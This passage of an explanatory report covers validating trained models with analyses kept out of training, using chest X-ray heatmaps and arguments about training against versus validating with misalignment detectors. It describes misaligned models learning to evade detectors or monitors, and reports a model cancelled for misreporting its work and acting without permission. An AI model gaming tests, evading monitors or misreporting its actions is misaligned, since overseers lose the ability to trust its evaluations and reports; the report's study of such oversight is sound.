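# Validating trained models with analyses kept out of training and inference

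## What does it mean to validate a model without feeding the result back?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. Once the weights are final, researchers usually examine the model by counting its errors on new cases, asking experts to grade its answers, or looking inside it for signs of how it arrives at them. Many papers state that researchers did not use this examination to guide training or to choose which version of the model to keep, and that it does not run when people use the model. Readers tend to give a good result more weight when the examination was kept separate in this way. How much more depends on how complete the separation was, and judging that requires some knowledge of how training and testing usually work.

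### Training, testing and the data for each

A network might read chest X-rays and output a probability of pneumonia. During training, a program shows it images with known diagnoses and computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. The program then computes the *gradient*, which tells it how to change each weight to lower the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in that direction. One full pass through the images is an *epoch*, and a copy of the weights saved during or after training is a *checkpoint*. Training doesn't adjust the *hyperparameters*, such as the step size or the number of epochs. Developers choose these themselves, often by trying several values. Using the trained network to make a prediction for an image is *inference*.

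A network with millions of weights can fit peculiarities of its training images, even the noise in a single picture. It then does well on those images and worse on new ones, which is called *overfitting*. To detect it, developers divide their data into three parts. They compute gradients on the training set and use the validation set to make choices such as the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. The test set is *held-out*, meaning that developers don't use it for training or for any choice during development. The name "validation set" is unfortunate, because developers use that set to build the model. The check that most people would call validation uses the test set.

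Shahi and Bagale (2025), in *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays*, followed this routine on a public collection of 5,856 images. They noticed that some patients had X-rays in both the training and test portions. This overlap is a form of *leakage*, in which a model or its developers get information that the evaluation assumes they don't have. A network might do well on a test image because it was trained on other X-rays of the same patient. So they pooled the images and divided them again by patient, with 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing. They trained seven networks for up to ten epochs, stopped a run after three epochs without improvement on the validation set, and kept the checkpoint that did best on that set. The networks classified 96 to 98% of the 906 test images correctly.

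Accuracy of that kind leaves open what a network responds to. It could be reading a marker in the corner of the film. A common way to look into this is a heatmap laid over the X-ray, and *CheXNet* (2017), an early and well-known pneumonia classifier, already came with them. The last layers of such a network hold a coarse grid of values for each visual pattern it has learned. Adding up the grids, each weighted by how much its pattern counts towards the diagnosis, gives the heat at every point of the image:

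$$M(x,y)=\sum_k w_k f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the strength of pattern $k$ at a point and $w_k$ its weight in the pneumonia score. Most current work uses a generalisation called Grad-CAM, which gets the weights from gradients and sets negative heat to zero. From there it is a short step to a single number, the share of the heat that lies inside the lungs:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{\text{lungs}} M(x,y)}{\sum_{\text{image}} M(x,y)}$$

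Shahi and Bagale computed nearly this quantity, but used only the strongest fifth of the heat values and a rough fixed outline of the chest, which they describe as "used solely for evaluation purposes". The quantity, called the lung share here, is a good running example because developers can use it in many ways.

### Two meanings of "post hoc"

In machine learning, a *post-hoc analysis* is an examination of a model after training, such as measuring the lung share of a finished network. Statisticians use the same term for an analysis chosen after seeing the results. They worry that any rich set of data contains some striking pattern by chance, and that a test built around that pattern will confirm it on the same data.

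An analysis done after training is post hoc in one sense, but it is post hoc in the statistician's sense only if it wasn't planned in advance. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and asked whether heatmaps help to spot the networks' errors there and elsewhere. They did all the heatmap work after training, but they had fixed three hypotheses before the analysis. Only the four analyses they added later, and labelled exploratory, are post hoc in both senses.

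*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) makes the statistician's distinction for a phone app that extracts drug names from photographs, listing comparisons planned in advance separately from those designed after looking at the photographs. It does not claim that any number in either group is a held-out result. From here on, this report uses "post-hoc analysis" in the machine-learning sense and describes the statistical sense explicitly when needed.

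### Six ways back into the model

An *evaluator* is whatever produces the verdict on a model, whether a metric, a test set, another model acting as judge, or a person. A *feedback route* is any path by which that verdict changes the model, its outputs, or which model the developers report.

| Feedback route | How the verdict gets back | With the lung share |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient or reward (a score that training pushes the model to raise) | Training adjusts the weights to improve the verdict | The loss includes a penalty for heat outside the lungs |
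| Data filtering | The verdict decides which examples the next training run contains | Developers drop training images with heat in the wrong place |
| Selection of models | The verdict decides which finished model gets reported | Developers keep the checkpoint with the highest share |
| Selection of outputs | The verdict decides which answers reach the user | The system withholds predictions with a low share |
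| Developers' own decisions | People read the verdict and change the design | Version two sees only the lungs |
| Shared components | Model and evaluator contain the same part, and with it the same errors | One program outlines the lungs for both |

Suppose a team has trained a pneumonia classifier for ten epochs, saved ten checkpoints, and can compute the lung share for any of them.

If a team chooses a checkpoint by other means and only reports the share of its strongest heat that falls inside the lung outline, that result cannot influence the model. Shahi and Bagale used their ratio this way. On test images with pneumonia, the average ratio ranged from 0.225 to 0.693, depending on the network and the type of infection. For five of the seven networks, it was below one half for both bacterial and viral cases, and the same five had a higher average on healthy chests than on diseased ones.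 Shahi and Bagale still conclude that their networks mostly attend to clinically meaningful lung regions. The ratios fit poorly with that conclusion, and readers can see the mismatch because nobody had adjusted the networks to improve the ratios.

If the team instead releases whichever of the ten checkpoints has the highest lung share, that checkpoint's measured share is biased upward, even though selection changes no weights and is a weaker pressure than training. If all ten checkpoints truly had a share of 0.60, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest measured share would be about 0.68 on average. Measuring the selected checkpoint again on fresh images removes this bias, but the result still doesn't support the claim that this way of training produces lung-focused networks, because the team selected the checkpoint for its high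 lung share.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, with accuracy instead of heat. They trained for ten epochs and kept the checkpoint with the best AUC on 202 validation images. (AUC is the chance that a network scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) They reported the AUC on those same 202 images as the result for the home hospital. For one network and one condition, a collapsed lung, it was 0.935, compared with 0.810 on images from another hospital. The change of hospital may well explain most of that drop, but selecting the checkpoint on the same images could explain some of it, and with so few images nobody can tell how much.

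Selecting a model by its explanations can be an open design choice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes choosing, among models that predict about equally well, the one whose explanations pass certain consistency checks. The same freedom can be abused. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) uses the term "explanation hackability" for a situation in which several near-optimal models rank the input features differently, so whoever picks the model also picks which features appear to matter, without losing performance.

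The team might instead compute the lung share on each training image, remove those with most of the heat on, say, a hospital's marker, and train again. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, describe one way to find such images. They trace a wrong prediction back to particular regions of particular training images, and report that this reveals harmful examples and shortcuts based on small patches. Tracing is an analysis, but deleting the images it finds feeds the result back into training. A higher lung share in the retrained network would then show that the filter worked as intended. To learn whether the filter was worth applying, the team could measure accuracy at a hospital whose images had no role in the filtering.

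A penalty in the loss is the most direct route of all. Hossain, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning To Focus*, train medical classifiers with

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \, \max(0,\; A_{\text{out}} - A_{\text{in}})$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss, $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are the average heat inside and outside the relevant anatomy, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. While the anatomy has the stronger heat the extra term is zero. When the background has it, the term pushes the weights. The penalty vanishes at inference, as the authors point out, and yet its effect stays in the weights. When they go on to show heatmaps that lie more neatly on the anatomy, the pictures mainly confirm that training reached the target it was given. The accuracy results are better evidence, because the penalty contained no diagnoses from the test images: with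 one standard network, accuracy on pneumonia X-rays rose from 89.90% to 92.15%.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measured how far heat and behaviour can diverge under such a penalty, using artificial images. The researchers placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds, added a shortcut such as a coloured square that tended to go with the right answer, and tested the networks on images where the shortcut didn't help. Training objectives that acted on the heatmap produced average gains of up to 14 percentage points in the share of heat on the clothing, but at most 1.6 points in accuracy. Training on copies with the background removed, which also removes the shortcut, improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points. All of the accuracy gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the same test.

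The team could also leave the network unchanged and withhold any prediction whose heatmap lies mostly outside the lungs. Some evidence supports this. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that whenever three networks misclassified a lung image, they had relied mainly on regions outside the lung. Chapagai and colleagues examined far more cases, 303,768 yes-or-no decisions per network across three sites, and found little benefit. On X-rays from Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the most chest-centred heatmaps lowered this to 50.3%, but keeping the half with the highest network confidence lowered it to 42.1%. At the home hospital, filtering by heatmap was slightly worse than not filtering, with 64.8% of positive findings false compared with 63.6%.

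The lung share over *all* predictions describes the classifier as well as it did before the output filter was added. Over the predictions that pass the filter, the share is uninformative, because it is high only as a result of the filter removing predictions with a low share. The team needs the true diagnoses to find out whether the filtered system is any better.

Developers can also feed the result back themselves, without a program. They see that the lung share is low and decide to train version two from scratch on only the lungs. The number is as valid as before for version one, but if the team measures version two on the same images, its number is no longer held-out, because those images prompted the redesign. Jayaraman's prescription reader shows how much test results can influence a system this way. The app had found 8% of the medications in 49 photographs and none of the 45 handwritten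 entries. Jayaraman examined the failures, found that the software cropped sloping lines so badly that the text recogniser read them as blank, and rebuilt the system with a better crop and a larger model. It then found 67% of the medications in the same photographs. The gain of 59 points (95% interval 40 to 78) is unlikely to disappear altogether on new prescriptions, but the interval accounts only for chance in the selection of documents, and all the handwriting came from one person.

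Version two of the X-ray classifier also involves the last route in the table. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) compared networks trained on full X-rays with networks trained on images showing only the lungs. The full-image networks scored higher while using areas outside the lungs. The lung-only networks had their heat mainly inside the lungs, which is nearly unavoidable when the images contain nothing else. If the program that cuts out the lungs also supplies the outline for the lung share, the check loses most of its meaning. When the program misses part of a lung, that part is missing from both the network's input and the score, so the check can't reveal the mistake. This is a feedback route only in a loose sense, because the result of the check doesn't go back to the model, but the effect on the evidence is similar.

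Chapagai and colleagues point out a closer tie, one that exists even when nobody crops anything. In networks that average their final grid before scoring, the heat adds up exactly to the score:

$$\sum_{x,y} M(x,y) = N\,(z-b)$$

with $N$ the number of grid cells, $z$ the score for the disease and $b$ a constant. The heatmap is the score spread out over the image, and in their words "not an independent measurement of the decision". The lung share escapes being redundant because it depends on where the heat lies, which the total leaves open.

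### Information flow, not timing

An evaluation feeds back into a model if a different result would have changed the weights, the outputs or the choice of model named in the paper. This is true no matter when the analysis ran, so the term "post hoc" is misleading because it sounds like a statement about time.

*From Score to Diagnosis* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PostDiag, a method for symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. When a search program proposes a formula, PostDiag fits the formula's coefficients on one part of the data and examines the result on another part, the audit set. It measures how poorly the formula fits the data in different regions and how much its behaviour changes when the coefficients are refitted on resampled data. These two measurements determine whether to keep, repair, simplify or rewrite the formula. A language model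 makes the edit, and the new version goes back to the search. The paper calls the method "search-independent" because it needs no access to the search program's inner workings, but its diagnoses are used to steer the search. The audit set therefore cannot also serve as held-out data for the final formula.

Temperature scaling is also called post hoc, but it changes what users see. It leaves the trained network's weights unchanged and divides the network's raw score by a constant $T$, which developers fit on validation data so that stated confidence matches actual accuracy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the fitted constants were between 0.75 and 0.82, which makes every prediction more extreme. At the second hospital, the average confidence of wrong predictions rose in all four combinations of network and disease, in one of them from 0.721 to 0.764. A step like this is part of the model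 and needs to be evaluated with it.

An analysis can also run during training without influencing the model. A script might compute the lung share after every epoch and write it to a file that nobody opens until the final model is fixed.

### Independence and validity

Closing every route by which a number could feed back into the model makes the number independent of the model's development, but does not ensure that it is valid, meaning that it measures what people think it measures. The lung share's validity is questionable even when nobody has used it to develop the model.

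Hospitals frame the chest differently, and a tightly framed X-ray will have more heat in the chest simply because the chest fills more of the image. Chapagai and colleagues correct for this by dividing the share of heat in the chest region by the fraction of the image that the region covers. If 60% of the heat falls in a region covering 40% of the image, the result is 1.5, and evenly spread heat gives 1. Heatmaps can also be coarse. One of the group's networks reduces a 320 by 320 pixel X-ray to a 10 by 10 grid, so each heatmap cell represents a block 32 pixels wide. Hossain and colleagues found that heat could spill outside the anatomy even after they had blanked out the background, partly because of this coarseness and partly because the outlines were imprecise. Heat outside the lungs is therefore weak evidence that a network used anything there.

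Heatmaps that highlight the lungs can be more seriously misleading. Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which one of their networks was confident that a patient had a collapsed lung. The heatmap highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of the 18 cases where the network was right and in all 8 where it was wrong. They suspect that the network had learned where the condition tends to appear in its training data. The sample was small and the heatmaps were judged by eye, but a much larger study by Chapagai and colleagues had similar results. For their convolutional network (the standard design for images), the corrected figure had a median between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong findings. When used to distinguish correct findings from wrong ones, it had an AUC of 0.484 at the home hospital, no better than chance, and 0.618 in Hanoi, compared with 0.685 for the network's own confidence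 there. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm rests on strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as it does in a real case.

The clearest example is the chest drain, a tube used to treat a collapsed lung, which lies across the lung area on the X-ray. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found an AUC of 0.85 for collapsed lungs among patients with drains and 0.77 among those without, and cites earlier work on one large dataset that found a wider gap, 0.94 against 0.77. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested several large pretrained networks on small collapses, training only a simple classifier on top of each. Most did well when a tube was present, but all did no better than guessing when it was absent. A network that detects the tube can have all its heat inside the lungs, and so a high lung share,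 yet miss patients who have not been treated. This can happen even if developers never optimised the lung share, used it to select a model or acted on it.

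## Why does a test say more about a model that was not trained to pass it?

Most tests of a model are imperfect, including the lung share, as the chest drains show. An imperfect test is still useful if good models pass it more often than bad ones, but training a model to pass can shrink or remove that difference.

Matt MacDermott quantified this in a March 2025 post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*. The post is about whether an AI system is *aligned*, meaning that it reliably does what people intend and has no conflicting aims of its own, but the reasoning applies to any quality that developers can only test imperfectly.

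### One good idea in ten

MacDermott imagines developers with a list of mostly bad ideas for training an AI system. A model trained with a randomly chosen idea has a 10% chance of being aligned, which is the *base rate*. The developers also have a fairly good test. Among models that come from the list, 90% of the aligned ones pass and 90% of the misaligned ones fail. But the test is easy to get round, because for any misaligned model that fails, some small change to its weights would make it pass and leave it just as misaligned.

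Suppose the developers use the test only after training is over. If a model fails, they discard it and train another with a new random idea, until one passes. Out of 1,000 training runs, 100 produce an aligned model, and 90 of those models pass. The other 900 runs produce misaligned models, of which 90 also pass. Half of the 180 models that pass are therefore aligned.

Suppose the developers add a penalty for failing the test to the loss. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step, might then turn every misaligned model that fails into a nearby misaligned model that passes. All 900 misaligned models would pass along with the 100 aligned ones, so a model that passes would still have only the base-rate 10% chance of being aligned. Even if the penalty turned only half of the failures in each group into passes, that chance would be 16%.

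The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. MacDermott presents the 10% as a conjecture about gradient descent, since nobody can be sure how a penalty changes the path training takes.

MacDermott's everyday example makes the conjecture plausible. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French, and their test is whether a person can translate "I want a million pounds". Alice stops people in the street and pays the first one who can translate it. That person very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase. The first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

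Researchers have compared gradient descent with resampling directly, although on a different question. With very small networks, they can draw random weights repeatedly until a network classifies all its training images correctly. This is a small-scale version of MacDermott's procedure. Fitting the training images is the test, and doing well on new images is the quality that people want. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, collected 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of handwritten zeros and sevens. The resampled networks classified 82.8% of new images correctly on average, compared with 96.3% for networks trained by gradient descent from a standard starting point. In this experiment, optimising for the test gave better models than resampling, but gradient descent reached only 83.6% from the poorer starting point used in an earlier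 study.

Theoretical results are mixed too. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) studied matrix factorisation, a simplified stand-in for a neural network. They proved that resampling gets worse as the network gets wider, until it is no better than ignoring the training data, but improves as the network gets deeper, until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

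So optimising for a test is not always worse than resampling. MacDermott's conjecture also requires that training reach a bad model that passes the test more easily than a good one. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes experiments in which training language models against lie detectors produced honesty in some conditions and evasion in others.

### More tests and more runs

If 18% of runs pass, developers need an average of about 5.6 runs (1/0.18) to get one model that passes. The table extends the calculation to other cases. Its figures hold if errors on different tests are independent and the weak test passes 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones.

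| Base rate | Tests that a model must pass | Runs that pass | Average runs needed | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | One good test | 18% | 5.6 | 50% |
| 10% | Two good tests | 9% | 11 | 90% |
| 1% | One weak test | 45% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 1% | Seven weak tests | 0.8% | 118 | 56% |

MacDermott raises the third case as a reasonable objection to the argument. If aligned models are very rare and tests are poor, keeping a test out of training achieves almost nothing. Combining tests can make up for their poor quality, as the last row shows, but it requires discarding more runs than any developer of large models could manage.

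The results also depend heavily on how many misaligned models pass the test. If the single good test caught 99% of them instead of 90%, then 91% of passing models would be aligned. If it caught 60%, only 20% would be. *calibrating alignment evals* points out that a 97% pass rate means very different things at a sensitivity of 60% and at one of 99%. MacDermott's 90% is an assumption that makes the arithmetic easy, and nobody has the true figure for a real alignment test.

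Whether the two tests are independent is just as uncertain. If the second good test missed half of the misaligned models that had got past the first, a model that passed both would have a 64% chance of being aligned instead of 90%. Evidence from software suggests that such overlap is common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same checks far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and a majority vote among five improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent errors. The paper also cites evidence that models' errors overlap more as the models become more capable. Using one AI model as the first test and another as the second therefore looks less promising.

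### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." MacDermott restates it in probabilities, with $A$ for alignment and $B$ for passing the test. Developers notice that $P(A \mid B)$, the chance of alignment given a pass, is high, so they optimise for $B$, but the chance of alignment they get is often only the base rate $P(A)$. If they instead resample until $B$ is true, they do get $P(A \mid B)$.

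*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of intelligent agents, lists four ways a measure can fail, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. Distinguishing them helps explain why a test is more informative about a model that was not trained to pass it.

In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure is simply an imperfect guide, as height is to skill at basketball, and whoever has the highest measurement has probably been lucky as well as good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the effect. If a true quality $X$ has mean $\mu$, and the measured value $\hat{X}$ adds independent noise $Z$ that averages zero, with both normally distributed, then

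$$E[X \mid \hat{X}=\hat{x}] = \mu + (\hat{x}-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If checkpoints' true lung shares vary around 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, then a checkpoint measured at 0.68 has an expected true share of 0.64. Resampling doesn't avoid this gap, but Bayes' rule accounts for it, which is why MacDermott's answer is 50% and not 90%.

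*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual cases, where the old relation between measure and quality no longer holds. Resampling until a model passes only draws from the models that the list of ideas ordinarily produces, and the developers know the test's accuracy for those models. *Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without improving the quality, as cropping X-rays to the lungs raises the lung share. *Adversarial* Goodhart occurs when someone with other aims games the measure, like the passers-by who read Bob's poster. Resampling doesn't change any individual model, so it creates no new way for either of these to happen. A misaligned model might still recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, but the 10% of misaligned models that pass already include such cases.

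There is also a precise sense in which resampling is the gentlest way to guarantee a pass. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D$ measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Let $P$ be the distribution of models that the list produces, $P_B$ the same distribution restricted to models that pass, and $Q$ the result of any other procedure whose models all pass. Then

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = D(Q \,\|\, P_B) + \log\frac{1}{P(B)}$$

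The first term on the right is zero only if $Q$ equals $P_B$, which is what resampling gives. With an 18% pass rate, resampling moves the distribution by $\log(1/0.18) \approx 1.7$, and any other method that guarantees a pass moves it further. A larger move isn't necessarily worse, though. Bob's poster and a good language course both increase the number of people who can translate the phrase.

Gentleness depends on having a fixed pass mark. Many developers keep the best scorer out of $n$ candidates instead, a method called *best-of-n*, and then the bar rises with every candidate they add. Gao and colleagues measured what happens when the candidates are a language model's answers to a prompt. They scored the answers with a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. Human judgements are expensive, so the largest reward model played the part of the humans, and the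 researchers trained smaller ones to imitate its verdicts. As $n$ grew, the score from the large model at first rose together with the score from the small one, and then it fell. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the original language model, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The divergence itself is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it grows slowly: about 6 at a thousand candidates and 10 at sixty thousand. The researchers fitted the curve on up to a thousand candidates and it predicted the results at sixty thousand.

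Gao and colleagues also trained the language model on the same scores by reinforcement learning, which adjusts weights to increase a reward. This moved the model much further from the original than selection did, but the relation between the two scores looked similar for both methods, and the true score peaked higher under reinforcement learning. These results suggest that selection is not always safer than training.

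Later work has confirmed the pattern for selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a rise followed by a fall is unavoidable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same pattern in standard best-of-n as the number of candidates increased. A common explanation is that the top-scoring answers among very many tend to be unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

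The harm from optimizing a measure depends on how often very large errors occur in it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. If huge errors are more common than huge true values, the highest scores come mostly from errors, and among those scores a higher score goes with a lower true value.

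A developer who takes the first model to pass a fixed threshold therefore has a better claim to MacDermott's 50% than one who trains twenty models and keeps the highest scorer. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest lung share is an example of keeping the highest scorer.

### When training on the test gives better odds

A user of the web forum LessWrong who writes as dil-leik-og answered MacDermott in *When is it Better to Train on the Alignment Proxy?*, where a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the quality one cares about. The reply accepts Bayes' rule and rejects the conclusion that developers with enough money for retries should always keep a good test out of training. It rests on the rule written in odds, with $T$ for passing the test:

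$$\frac{P(A \mid T)}{P(\neg A \mid T)} = \frac{P(T \mid A)}{P(T \mid \neg A)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

The last fraction is the base odds of alignment. The one before it is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often aligned models pass than misaligned ones. In MacDermott's example the base odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the odds after passing are even. Adding the penalty reduces the likelihood ratio to 1 but does not change the base odds.

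But every quantity in the formula depends on how the developers train, and dil-leik-og objects that training on a proxy can change the base odds too. Suppose it raises the base rate from 10% to 60% but lowers the likelihood ratio to 1, so that passing the test provides no evidence. The odds after passing are then 1.5 to 1, or 60%, which is higher than the 50% from resampling. If every model passes, training on the proxy also takes far fewer training runs, because the first is enough. If the likelihood ratio fell only from 9 to 3, a base rate of 25% would be enough to match resampling.

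MacDermott expects training on a test to make models better at hiding, but the reply argues that it could improve the models themselves, largely because of timing. A weak model early in training may be unable to fake a pass, so pushing it towards good behaviour then could shape its actual values. If values tend to stick once they have formed, the model keeps them after it becomes capable enough to cheat. The reply notes that cultural tests that work on children often fail with adults. By the end of training the test may be worthless, but more of the models would be aligned than if nobody had used it.

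The reply sketches a procedure in which developers train a model to a low level of ability, ask it whether it is aligned, and resample until one says yes. They then continue with a course of training that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones, asking the question throughout and penalising wrong answers. The finished model will almost certainly claim to be aligned, so its answer is no evidence that it is. The procedure helps only if such a course of training exists, which is an open question.

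The post also disputes the assumption behind MacDermott's second result, that misaligned models that fail the test are a short distance from those that pass. Distance alone doesn't determine which model training produces. A reward of one unit for passing will hardly matter if the rest of the loss already favours the failing model by ten units, and if it favours the passing model by ten, most misaligned models would pass without the reward. The extra unit teaches misaligned models to pass only when the rest of the loss is nearly equal for both. Ordinary training objectives also contain many rough proxies for good behaviour, so these already affect the base rate even when a developer leaves one test out of training.

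None of this makes training on a proxy a safe default, and dil-leik-og says that always training on one is also a mistake. A badly chosen proxy can push the likelihood ratio below 1, which makes a pass evidence against alignment. For example, if a test rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a mostly aligned model with small faults will admit them and lose points, while a misaligned model will admit nothing. Training on that test could also lower the base rate of aligned models.

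Developers in the 60% case can't tell that they are in it, because all their models pass whether the base rate has risen to 60% or stayed at 10%. To tell the difference, they need a second test that had no part in training. If that test is as good as MacDermott's, they can also use it to filter their models. Applied to models with a base rate of 60%, it raises the chance of alignment to 93%, and 58% of runs pass, so they need 1.7 runs on average. Keeping both tests out of training gives 90% after 11 runs. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends using some proxies for training and the rest for evaluation. It adds that the benefit depends on how far the two groups share their failures, because a model that has learned to deceive the first test may deceive a similar one without further training.

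### Correlated ideas, small budgets and developers who learn

MacDermott's calculation treats each training idea as a separate draw with its own 10% chance of working. Real ideas come from people who read the same papers and often build on the same kind of model, so they may work or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first run still means a 50% chance of alignment. But a first failure is strong evidence that none of the ideas works, so a pass on the second run then means only a 10% chance of alignment, and a first pass on the third run means about 1%. Developers who keep trying ideas until a model passes will eventually get a pass whether or not the ideas work, so the chance that the passing model is aligned averages out to the original 10%. In a milder case, where there is an even chance that no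 idea works or that each has a 20% chance of working, the same procedure gives a 35% chance of alignment.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) looked for this sort of overlap across seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which techniques might fail. They tentatively concluded, from theory alone, that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once. In their example, ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, and once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. The overlap may grow as AI systems do more of the research. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, expects that shared weights, data and training could make research by AI systems more correlated than research by humans.

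At dil-leik-og's illustrative price of $10 billion for one large training run, the average of 5.6 runs would cost about $56 billion. Developers would have to plan for twelve runs to have a 90% chance of at least one pass. If they can afford only three, there is a 55% chance that all three fail, and after spending that much they may be tempted to release the last model anyway. Developers who always release something by the third run end up with an aligned model 23% of the time, less than half as often as the 50% figure would lead them to expect. If they can afford only one run, they can use a test kept out of training only to decide whether to stop. If they won't stop, only the chance that the first run produces an aligned model matters, and the argument for putting the proxy into training is then at its strongest.

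Developers do sometimes cancel a release over safety concerns. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that the model was less reliable than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done, and that it would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation. Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons, so it is little evidence that the industry is ready to discard five models for every one it keeps.

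OpenAI's response also differed from MacDermott's procedure, which draws another idea at random. According to Zeff, the company will work on the safety of future models, presumably with these failures in mind. MacDermott grants that in ordinary validation, too, developers use earlier scores to decide what to try next and usually aim for the highest score they can get. MacDermott still considers this much closer to resampling than to gradient descent, and thinks developers overfit far less to validation data than to training data. The size of that difference depends on how often they consult the validation data.

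Learning from failures can work better than blind resampling. dil-leik-og argues that the best use of a good test and several retries is to identify bad training ideas and drop them. If the test's accuracy is known and no model has trained on it, developers can use an idea's pass rate to estimate its base rate, the share of its models that are actually good. With MacDermott's figures, a pass rate of 18% implies a base rate of 10%, and a pass rate of 58% implies a base rate of 60%. Developers could estimate this on cheaper trial runs before a large one, though a small model may be a poor guide to a big one. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* similarly argues that there is value in iterating on methods against a detector of misalignment, or even training against it, especially if the detector is robust.

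How much a pass tells us depends on how developers responded to the earlier failure. Suppose a model exaggerates what it has accomplished, and engineers discover that its training rewarded reports of success without checking them. If they correct the reward, they raise the base rate, and the honesty test probably remains about as informative as before. If they add training examples that resemble the test questions, the model may learn to answer those questions and keep exaggerating elsewhere. In both cases, an outsider sees only that one model failed and its successor passed. MacDermott's 90% figures apply only to models from the original list of ideas, so after either change the developers would have to measure the test's accuracy again, on models whose alignment they know by some other means.

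## How often can the same held-out data be consulted?

Developers can test a model, change it and test again without training on the test data. But each score carries a little information about the particular examples in the test set, and developers who act on the scores build that information into the next model. After enough rounds, a high score may mean only that the model suits those examples. How fast this happens depends more on whether each test depends on earlier results than on the number of tests.

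### A thousand questions fixed in advance

Take a test set of $n$ examples drawn at random from some population, and call a model's accuracy on the whole population its true accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the measured accuracy is likely to stray from the true one. For $k$ models that developers chose without any knowledge of the test set,

$$P(\text{some estimate is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

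With 10,000 examples and one model, the right-hand side is 5% when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.014, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence. With 1,000 models, all the estimates are simultaneously within about 2.3 points, and with a million models the margin is only 3.0 points.

The margin grows slowly because each model's chance of a misleading score shrinks exponentially as the margin widens. The inequality adds up these chances across models, which gives the factor $k$, but a slightly wider margin offsets a much larger $k$. A team with a large test set can therefore make a great many comparisons if it lists them beforehand.

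### One question that depends on the answers

The calculation is no longer valid if the choice of models depends on the test results. Blum and Hardt (2015) demonstrate this in *The Ladder* with an attack on prediction contests like those on Kaggle, a website where teams submit predictions and see their scores on a public leaderboard.

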